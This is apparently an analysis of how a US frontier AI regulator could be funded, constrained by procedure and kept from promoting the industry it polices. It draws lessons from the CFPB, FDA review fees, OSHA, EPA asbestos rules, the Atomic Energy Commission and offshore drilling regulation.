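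The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve under a 2010 statute, so Congress does not vote on its funding each year. Lenders sued, arguing that this arrangement violated Congress's exclusive power to appropriate money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, holding that the statute was itself a valid appropriation. Congress could therefore fund an AI regulator through a standing transfer too.

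But Congress can still change a funding arrangement after a court has approved it. In July 2025 Republicans lowered the CFPB's funding cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which cut that year's cap to $446 million. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Budget bill includes huge cuts to CFPB budget* (2025), they had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that out. They made the cut through budget reconciliation, a process designed for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Repealing the bureau's powers would normally have taken 60 votes.

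The president could cut the bureau's funding without Congress. In February 2025 Trump fired the director and put Russell Vought, his budget chief, in charge. Vought asked the Fed for nothing and ran the bureau on its reserves, which he called "excessive". The Justice Department (2025) later backed him, arguing that the Fed had no money the bureau could lawfully draw on. The statute funds the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings", which the department interpreted as profits, and the Fed was losing money.

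Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected that reading in December 2025 and held that "earnings" means revenue. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that her interpretation raises a constitutional problem of its own. Under her order, Vought requested $145 million in January 2026 and $75.8 million in March. The Congressional Research Service found that the staff had by then fallen to 1,174, a third below its 2024 level.

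The fight over the bureau's funding continued into the fall. In July, Vought urged a House panel to further restrict the bureau's funding and authority (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*). In September, a federal judge in Oregon ruled that his successor, Mark Paoletta, must request the money the bureau needs, according to the attorney general's office of Maryland, one of the states that sued (*Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*). The ruling can be appealed. Two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry (2026), *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee have a bill to restore the funding and guarantee it (Berry (2026), *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*), but Trump could veto it.

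The bureau's founders assumed that its director would want to request funding. That was reasonable in 2010, when the statute also stopped a president from firing the director at will. The Supreme Court removed that protection in 2020, and the funding rule then worked against the bureau because a president could install a director who would not request the money. An AI statute could avoid this by making the transfer automatic. A hostile head might still leave the money unspent, but it would remain available to a successor.

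### What drug-review fees did at the FDA

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long to review new drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews, provided that the fees added to its appropriation instead of replacing it and that it committed to deadlines. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate new goals, and the current version expires in September 2027. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The company pays this fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so reviewers earn nothing extra by approving it.

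The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. In a 2003 study, Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues credited the extra staff and found no sign that it mattered whether fees or appropriations paid for them.

The deadlines may have had a cost. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn showed that approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times:

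| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of a withdrawal were five and a half times as high. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had these problems, so the true effect could be small or very large.

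Three FDA officials replied that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected the data and said the pattern remained, and a larger 2012 analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues found it again. The pattern could also arise because reviewers approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until the deadline, though the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult too.

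Even if the deadlines caused harm, the program as a whole may have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate for the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years of life.

The safety finding is about deadlines, so it is not a reason to reject fees. Congress could charge frontier developers for testing without promising them an answer by a fixed date. Developers would probably fight for a deadline, and if they got one, the regulator should at least be able to extend it when testers find something they do not understand.

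### When companies can choose their regulator

Before 2011, an American mortgage lender could choose among several kinds of charter, each with a different regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, which specialize in home loans, and funded itself with fees it charged them. If a large lender changed its charter, its fees went to a different agency.

Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as its regulator in March 2007. Appelbaum and Nakashima reported in the *Washington Post* the following year that the agency had presented itself to Countrywide's executives as a less antagonistic regulator. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift the OTS supervised, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate investigation led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn. OTS examiners recorded more than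 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual between 2004 and 2008, but their superiors took no formal enforcement action until 2008. The thrift collapsed that September in the largest bank failure in American history. In 2010, Congress voted to abolish the OTS.

Fees were probably only part of the problem. Thrifts held mostly mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them under any regulator, and banks that answered to other agencies failed too. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could compare regulators fairly because federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. The federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. The researchers traced the difference to state supervisors' concern for local economies and, to some extent, their resources. They found no support for self-interest as an explanation for the states' leniency.

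Congress can prevent this kind of shopping by giving frontier developers one federal regulator and making its assessment compulsory. The regulator's dependence on a few payers is harder to remove. If the three leading developers split the bill equally, each would supply a third of the budget, more than twice the share of the OTS's budget that Washington Mutual supplied. The regulator would have reason to fear losing any of them, for example through a merger. A safer rule would fix the total budget first and divide it among whichever developers remain.

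### What $100 million buys

The June draft of the Obernolte-Trahan bill authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a high-quality AI engineer earns. At that rate, hiring 100 engineers would use the whole budget and leave nothing for computing power, lawyers or a secure building.

Most federal employees' salaries are capped at $197,200 in 2026. The June draft would cap CAISI salaries at the vice president's official salary, about $292,000. The table shows how many engineers the agency could hire at each salary, first if it spent its whole budget on their pay and then if it kept $40 million for everything else. The table excludes benefits, which add roughly a third to the cost of a federal salary.

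| Pay per engineer | Engineers for $100 million | Engineers for $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 100 | 60 |
| $292,000 | 342 | 205 |
| $197,200 | 507 | 304 |

With the cheapest option, the regulator can hire five times as many people for the same money, if engineers who can test a frontier model will work for a fifth of the pay. Some will, for reasons discussed in a later section. But many tests need a few people who can recognize a new kind of danger, and a larger team can't make up for not having them.

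If the agency spent the other $40 million renting advanced AI chips at an assumed $3 an hour, it could run about 1,500 of them around the clock. That is enough for a lot of testing but far too little to train a model like the ones the agency would be checking. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than five years. The agency could save money by running its tests on the developer's own machines, but it would then have to trust the developer's account of what was running on them.

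The developers could easily afford a bigger budget for the regulator. If five companies with $5 billion each in revenue split a $100 million assessment equally, each would pay 0.4 percent of its revenue.

### A levy on computing power

Thomas would put the levy on compute providers, the companies that run the data centers, rather than directly on developers. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI computing. The levy would also cover foreign models running in American data centers, and no single developer would pay enough to have much influence over the regulator. The statute would set a minimum and maximum levy as percentages of spending on computing. Thomas designed the levy for a private body under government supervision, but Congress could also use it to fund a public agency.

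The lower bound is the most valuable part. The CFPB's funding had an upper bound but no lower one, which is why Vought could request zero funding. An upper bound would reassure companies that the agency could not tax them at will. It should also help the charge survive a legal challenge, since in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a charge on telephone companies that pays for service in poor and rural areas, even though Congress had never set a rate for it.

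Percentages are a poor way to set the bounds, though. Suppose Americans spend $200 billion a year on AI computing and the levy must stay between 0.03 and 0.1 percent, which would give the regulator between $60 million and $200 million. If spending doubled, the regulator would have to collect at least $120 million, even if it had no more work. If spending halved in a crash, its minimum would fall to $30 million, perhaps just as struggling developers were cutting back on safety. Bounds in dollars that rise with the pay of AI engineers would follow the regulator's costs more closely.

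The levy would also dilute the developers' influence less than it first appears, because a few of the same companies would still pay the most. Google trains its own models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. The statute would also have to count the computing a company does in its own data centers, or Google would pay less than a rival that rents computing. Most payers would have nothing to do with frontier models. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could fairly ask why it should pay to supervise OpenAI. The best answer is that its share would be tiny, and that a narrower charge would leave the regulator dependent on a handful of developers.

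### Separate money for standards

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a digital-policy researcher (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy), proposes dividing the funding by task. Only non-industry money would fund defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. The paper cites credit ratings as a warning, because the companies that issued bonds also paid for the ratings, and the public lost trust in that arrangement in the 2008 financial crisis.

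The comparison applies mainly to industry money that a company can take elsewhere. A bond issuer could switch rating agencies, much as Countrywide could change regulators, but a developer that owes a compulsory assessment cannot threaten to leave. If Congress fixes the amount and every developer has to pay, industry money is far less corrupting, and a strict ban on using it for standards may be unnecessary.

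Banning industry funding would not free the regulator from outside influence. Companies that pay for the testing tools can still influence which dangers are easy to measure, and people who write standards tend to write them around what they can measure. Other funding sources also bring influence. Appropriations give subcommittee chairs leverage over the regulator, and private donors have their own views about AI.

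Nguyen and colleagues also want companies to commit to several years of funding and to model access in the same agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. That would improve a voluntary scheme, but a statute requiring both would be safer, because an angry developer could still refuse to renew a voluntary agreement, and the evaluators would then lose the money and the models together.

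Funding standards work separately is still worthwhile, because the work is cheap. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes an independent research institute with about fourteen scholars, costing $12 million a year and funded by an endowment that donors could never take back. If the institute spent 4 percent of the endowment each year, it would need $300 million at the start. A regulator costing $100 million a year would need $2.5 billion on the same terms, which makes an endowment far less practical for inspections and testing.

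The institute would study AI governance rather than regulate, but a standards office could be about as small. Congress could fund that office through an appropriation and the inspectors through an assessment. Appropriators who wanted to punish the regulator could then delay new standards, but the inspectors could keep enforcing existing ones.

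## How do procedural rules limit what a regulator can do and how fast?

A regulator with secure funding and a friendly president still has to follow its statute's procedures when it uses its powers. It may have to publish a draft, answer comments or prove a danger before it can act. Lawyers usually defend these steps as sources of fairness and good evidence. Some political scientists also explain them as a way for the coalition that created an agency to steer it without monitoring it.

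### Procedure as a means of control

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast made this argument in a 1987 article and developed it in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They started from the premise that an agency is hard to correct after it has acted.

When an agency departs from what a law intended, politicians may be unable to agree on a correction. Suppose they rate AI rules on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 100 (very strict). The House wants 30, the Senate 50 and the president 70, and they pass a law meant to produce 50. The new agency then issues rules at 65. The House and Senate want to return to 50, but the president prefers 65 and can veto their bill. The agency could have picked any number from 30 to 70, and at least one of the three would have had reason to block a correction.

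The coalition therefore has to control the agency in advance. If its members know exactly what they want, they can write it into the statute. If the subject is too technical or changes too fast for that, they can decide who will later influence the agency.

Legislators can use procedural rules to control an agency, for example by making it move slowly and in public. Companies and advocacy groups then learn of its plans early and complain to their allies in Congress, who can intervene before the new policy has gained supporters of its own. Legislators can rely on these groups as a "fire alarm" instead of watching the agency themselves.

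Congress can also choose who bears the burden of proof, and that party usually loses when the science is uncertain. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but for most of the twentieth century the government had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it.

An agency's budget and the standard it must meet in court can also favor one side. An agency that can pay for its own research and faces lenient court review can act for people who are poorly organized. If it has little money and must meet a high standard in court, it will depend on information from the companies it regulates.

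McCubbins and colleagues illustrate the theory with air pollution. In 1970 Congress let the EPA make rules with few formalities. Courts then read the law as requiring the EPA to keep clean areas clean, which the coalition had not expected and could not agree to undo. In 1977 Congress made the agency keep a fuller written record and explain its reasons, which would make further surprises less likely.

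The theory has some weak points. Courts invented many procedures to protect people's rights, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies to nearly every agency, so no single coalition designed those steps for its own purposes. McCubbins and colleagues agree that courts are a major source of procedure but reply that Congress often requires more than courts do. Moe's explanation also fits many of these extra steps, since opponents may ask for them just to cause delay.

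Woods found evidence against the theory in a survey of state administrators. Administrators whose agencies had to analyze the costs and benefits of their rules reported that elected officials had less influence over the rules' content. Perhaps a formal analysis helps staff resist political pressure. The survey measured perceptions and could not establish what caused them, but it suggests that some procedures weaken politicians' control.

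Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected groups to alert politicians to problems, does not help people who do not know they are in danger. Frontier developers will read every proposed rule, but the future victims of an AI accident cannot send in comments. A coalition that wanted to protect them would have to pay someone to represent them or give the agency enough money to do its own research on the danger.

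### From proposal to courtroom

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a rule on the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks. The Under Secretary's staff would first meet developers and other interested groups, then draft the rule and estimate its costs and benefits.

That estimate would be hard to make because nobody has the data to tell whether the yearly chance of a disaster is, say, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Suppose the rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. At one in 1,000, the expected benefit is $100 million a year and the rule is worthwhile, but at one in 10,000 the benefit is only $10 million, less than the rule costs.

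An important rule then goes to the president's regulatory office, OIRA, which can ask for changes. After that the agency publishes the proposal, takes comments, revises the text, and sends it back to OIRA before issuing the final version. Some of these stages have standard time limits:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| White House review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Public comment | Normally at least 60 days |
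| White House review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Delay before a major rule takes effect | 60 days |

The first three stages can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or read the comments. The July bill allows 180 days for everything up to the final rule. The White House can work faster if the president wants the rule, but the deadline would be very hard to meet without its help.

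Congress can still cancel the final rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses must pass a resolution, which senators cannot filibuster, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so the risk is greatest just after the White House changes parties. OSHA began work in 1992 on a rule about repetitive-strain injuries and finished it in November 2000. Congress canceled it four months later, under a new president. An agency cannot reissue a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

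A company that dislikes the rule can also sue. Judges usually ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which includes ignoring important evidence or failing to explain a choice. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

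The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, advises Congress to give any new AI agency express authority to interpret unclear terms. *Loper Bright* allows this, within constitutional limits. The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives already grants such authority in places. For example, it requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for when a change to a model is a "substantial modification". But it defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" only as one that is "present or impending" and does not assign anyone to decide how soon "impending" is, so a judge would probably have to decide during an emergency.

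A regulator may also need a jury trial to impose some fines. The SEC used to impose many fines through its own administrative judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a hedge fund manager whom the SEC had fined for fraud was entitled to a jury trial, because the claim resembled the kind of suit that juries had traditionally heard. The Court did not overturn a 1977 decision that let OSHA's appeals commission fine employers without a jury. An AI developer fined for lying in a safety report would therefore probably have a stronger claim to a jury trial than one fined for breaking a technical rule.

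The July bill avoids the question by sending all its fines to federal court, where the judge does not work for the regulator. But the Under Secretary cannot sue, so the office would depend on the attorney general, whom the president can fire, or on state attorneys general, who can bring some of the cases. *Jarkesy* is less of an obstacle to emergency orders, since an order to stop using a model is not a fine.

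### Eight years for a safety standard

At OSHA, these steps have added up to years. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) timed the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, including 39 months after OSHA published a proposal. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. These figures understate the delay because they leave out unfinished standards, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997.

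Officials and outside experts blamed OSHA's slowness in setting standards on additional procedures, changing priorities and demanding court review. OSHA had to show that each standard was technically and economically feasible in every industry it covered. Its staff had to visit workplaces to research this, but they could usually enter only if the employer agreed. Designing a survey of employers and getting White House approval for it added at least a year.

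OSHA's average time to write a rule is a poor estimate for an AI regulator, which would have only a few companies to study. But the AI regulator could have just as much trouble getting access to those companies. If it can inspect a developer only when it suspects a violation, it will have to base its rules on whatever developers choose to show it.

Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. But Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, so the timetables may not explain the whole difference.

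An emergency power is of little use to a regulator if gathering the required evidence takes as long as making an ordinary rule. OSHA can issue a temporary standard immediately when workers face a grave danger. But when GAO published its study, OSHA had not used this power since 1983, because it found the necessary evidence too hard to compile. OSHA used the power again during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the Supreme Court blocked its vaccine-or-test rule for large employers in January 2022.

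### How the EPA failed to ban asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of proof on the government. Tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market could stay there without safety testing. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" remedy that gave adequate protection.

The EPA made asbestos its test case because scientists already agreed that it caused cancer. The agency began work in 1979 and banned nearly all asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

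The judges objected that the EPA had compared only two possibilities, a ban and no further action. They wanted it to start with the mildest remedy, such as warning labels, and move to a stricter one only after showing that the milder one would not be enough. They also objected that the EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, though asbestos can take decades to kill, and had then relied on the uncounted later lives to justify the cost. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. The EPA had also revealed one of its main methods of estimating exposure only after its hearings had ended, so companies had no chance to challenge it.

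The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that section until Congress rewrote the law in 2016. Democrats accepted broader preemption of state chemical laws in return for a clause that stops the agency from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" test. In 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that companies were still importing.

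Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, argues that the Democrats made concessions to fix the wrong problem. The EPA's archives show that White House officials spent years disputing whether the EPA or OSHA should deal with asbestos. The EPA also refused to put numbers on many of the benefits of its asbestos ban. Rothschild thinks the ban could have passed a cost-benefit test with information the EPA already had.

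Her evidence makes it hard to blame the ban's defeat on the burden of proof alone. But better numbers on the benefits would have answered only some of the court's objections. The EPA would still have had to analyze every milder remedy, because the statute itself required it.

The July FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for emergency orders, because the secretary of commerce can suspend a dangerous model even if the developer could fix it with a milder measure. The bill's standard for ordinary safeguards is more worrying, because it treats them as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator would have to put a value on both the benefits and the risk, and could accept a higher chance of disaster from a very useful model than from a less useful one.

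### Rules for models that keep changing

The AI evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If that pace continued for m months, the horizon would grow by a factor of:

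2^(m/3.6)

If a regulator began writing a rule when the best public models could handle 27-hour tasks, the best public models would handle tasks of about 84 hours by the end of a 180-day rulemaking, roughly triple the starting length. If the rule took a year, they would handle 270-hour tasks, a tenfold increase.

This calculation is only an illustration, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, the pace may change, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The formula gives an implausible growth of more than 1,800-fold over the 39 months that OSHA typically took after a proposal. But it does show that a rule that names particular tests may be out of date when it takes effect. A rule that requires a developer to test for biological weapons risk, and to justify its methods, will last longer.

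Slow rules can also leave a gap in the law. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal standards exist, developers may be bound by neither for a time. The July FRONTIER Act carries this risk because it does not delay preemption but gives developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

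### Four provisions in the AI bills

The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. This protects smaller companies from an official who wants to extend the law to them, and investors can be confident that a model below the threshold will stay below it unless Congress acts.

But efficiency gains will make the compute threshold less accurate. Suppose developers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and the law would no longer cover it, although it would be equally capable. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, but forbids lowering it, which is the only change that could bring a missed model under the law. Congress could allow reductions and still protect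 small companies, for example by limiting how far one rule can lower the threshold and keeping the separate minimums for a developer's revenue and AI spending.

Under the same bill, provisional emergency orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90. Expiry protects a developer from an official who suspends a model and then never reviews the decision. The secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

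A developer has the least protection when a provisional order is first issued. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must share the evidence and prove the case, but also decides it. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until it becomes final. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have done the same damage before any court reviewed it.

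Expiry also creates a risk for the public, because a model can still be dangerous when the order expires after 90 days. The secretary would have to renew the order about four times a year, and a secretary who wanted to help the developer could let it lapse. The bill requires the secretary to publish a decision to cancel a final order, but only requires the secretary to report a lapse to congressional committees. Requiring a public explanation in both cases would make it harder to let an order lapse unnoticed.

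The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. This gives developers the best protection from arbitrary orders, because an independent judge hears both sides before they lose anything, but a dangerous model would stay available while the court decides. Commerce could also lose a good case by failing to document it well enough, which is why the EPA lost on asbestos.

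Whether officials or judges should act first depends largely on how far Congress trusts the officials. Suppose pausing a model for a week costs $100 million, and leaving a dangerous one available for that week would cost $10 billion on average. Pausing first is cheaper if more than one in a hundred of the officials' warnings are right. But that calculation leaves out the harm from officials who use pauses to punish critics. A compromise would let the secretary suspend a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Temporary restraining orders that federal judges issue without hearing the other side have a similar limit, normally 14 days.

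OpenAI proposed a different default in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a time limit set by statute. If it ran late because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This protects developers from an agency that blocks a product by never reaching a decision. It matters most to small developers, which may run out of money while they wait. But as Khan points out, the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Anyone who wanted to weaken testing could cut CAISI's budget and let the deadlines pass. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly.

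Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, so if it missed a deadline the public would lose only a warning. Automatic release after a missed deadline would do much more harm under a law that let the regulator refuse permission. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead. The clock should also start only when the developer has provided full access, and stop whenever the developer fails to answer a question. The FDA's Frances Kelsey used a similar power to restart the clock when she held up thalidomide.

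## What happens when one agency both promotes and polices an industry?

Officials with the power to stop a dangerous product may still choose not to, often because they are also supposed to help the industry grow. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend a frontier model. But in July 2025 President Trump had already told the Commerce Department to run a program promoting exports of American AI, and suspending a leading model would set that program back.

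### Why the measurable goal tends to win

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' scores on basic skills tests, the teachers will spend more time on those skills and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A fixed salary may produce better teaching.

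They proved a version of this for a builder who is remodeling a house. The builder divides the working day between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which the owner cannot. The owner pays:

αx + β

Here x is measured speed, α is the bonus for each unit of speed, and β is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some care. They also assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum alone and doesn't mind how that work is divided between speed and care. If α is zero, the owner can ask for a sensible mix. If α is above zero, only extra speed earns more money, so the builder stops taking care. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the owner values speed.

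Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The first worker can then work for bonuses without neglecting anything that is hard to measure.

Congress and the White House reward agencies with money and praise. Suppose an agency has 50 people issuing drilling permits and 50 inspecting rigs, and the chance of a major accident is 1 percent a year. Its director moves 30 of the inspectors to permits. Royalties rise by $40 million a year, and the chance of an accident rises to 2 percent. If an accident costs $10 billion, the expected loss grows by $100 million a year, and the public is $60 million a year worse off.

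The director will probably never find this out. The chance of a four-year term without an accident is about 96 percent (0.99⁴) with all the inspectors in place and about 92 percent (0.98⁴) after the move. So after the move, Congress will see $160 million in extra royalties and no accident in about 92 terms out of 100.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies this reasoning to federal agencies and argues that they systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. This can happen even if no company has captured the agency and its officials want exactly what Congress wants. The interference matters as well as the difficulty of measurement, because an agency can pursue two goals together without much trouble when work on one also helps the other.

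Officials could in principle solve the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because an agency's history and its staff's professional training pull it toward its main mission, and some goals can't be measured at all. Congress can make the difficult decisions itself, but it delegated them to save time. It can also split the agency, or let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions or veto them. A veto protects the neglected goal better than comments do, but it causes more delay and more lawsuits.

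### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to make sure it was safe. No private nuclear industry existed yet, and Congress wanted one. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) describes mounting allegations through the 1960s and early 1970s that the commission's safety programs were not rigorous enough to prevent a disaster. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission's licensing boards were ignoring most environmental damage unless an outsider raised it. At hearings that began the next year, engineers from the commission's own laboratories doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed.

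Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate research agency, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion.

Less than five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected wider safety questions. It also saw signs that the old promotional philosophy had survived the split, which is unsurprising because the NRC had inherited its regulatory staff from the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC then became much stricter, and no American power reactor has had a comparable accident since. The shock of the accident probably contributed more to this improvement than the 1974 law did.

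Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The government then moved safety regulation to the environment ministry, much as the US Congress had separated regulation from promotion in 1974.

### A change of wording at the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had a duty to promote the industry it regulated. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested making the airline prove again that it was fit to fly, but the agency had not done so.

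That October Congress made safety and security the FAA's highest priorities and struck out much of the language about promotion, but it left the agency's organization alone. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they meant to address a public perception that the FAA's two duties conflicted, not to change what the agency did. The amended statute, as quoted by Biber, still required the administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

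The 1996 law is therefore a poor test of separating promotion from policing. US passenger airlines later had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, but flying had been getting safer for decades before Congress changed the wording. The FAA also kept relying heavily on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, including Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Offshore drilling, split in 2010 and rejoined in 2026

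The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Within a month, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and royalties.

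Former senator Bob Graham, co-chair of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, said the conflict of missions had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

Carrigan studied MMS in detail and found little support for this. The royalty collectors were based in Colorado, far from the Gulf offices that oversaw drilling, and the two groups used separate systems. The drilling regulators did not even give the collectors production data that would have helped them audit oil companies. Before 2010, Congress criticized MMS mostly for collecting royalties badly, which would be surprising if the agency had been sacrificing safety for revenue.

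Congress itself seems to have favored the measurable goal. Between 1983 and 1997, it cut inflation-adjusted funding for offshore safety regulation by 24 percent, while the royalty staff grew from 466 to 691. Auditors can find missing royalties, and legislators then spend money to fix the problem, but nobody can see the effect of having too few inspectors until something goes wrong.

Carrigan takes the conflict between leasing and safety more seriously. The Interior Department had put those two jobs in one division of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because two older agencies had coordinated them badly. That helped the staff work together, but it also let the division lean toward drilling when politicians and the public wanted more oil.

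Separation did not quickly produce a good safety regulator. Government Executive's *Interior’s reorganization after Gulf oil spill falls short* (2012) reported that Congress's auditors at GAO had found mixed results, including missing data and difficulty gauging risk. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the new safety bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the spill and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. The bureau had also reversed a reform that made environmental inspectors report to headquarters instead of to regional managers. It filled in the missing policies in 2017 and 2018, six years or more after it opened.

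Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, thought Salazar had not gone far enough, because the new divisions still reported to the same senior official. They wanted a separate safety authority within Interior. Their commission also pointed out that no congressional committee oversaw offshore safety separately from oil development and royalties.

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reunited leasing and safety in a single agency, the Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff as problems. It adds that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies' operations, and that the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Former investigators have warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight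 (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, reports that the administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent.

Burgum kept royalty collection separate but put leasing and safety under one boss. If Carrigan is right, Burgum removed the more useful of the two separations. Leasing and safety staff need to share information, but they could have done so without sharing a boss whom the White House will judge by leases issued and oil produced.

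### Do agencies with two jobs perform worse?

Carrigan also compared 144 federal agencies, using scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave to government programs for meeting their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about as large after he accounted for budgets and political leanings.

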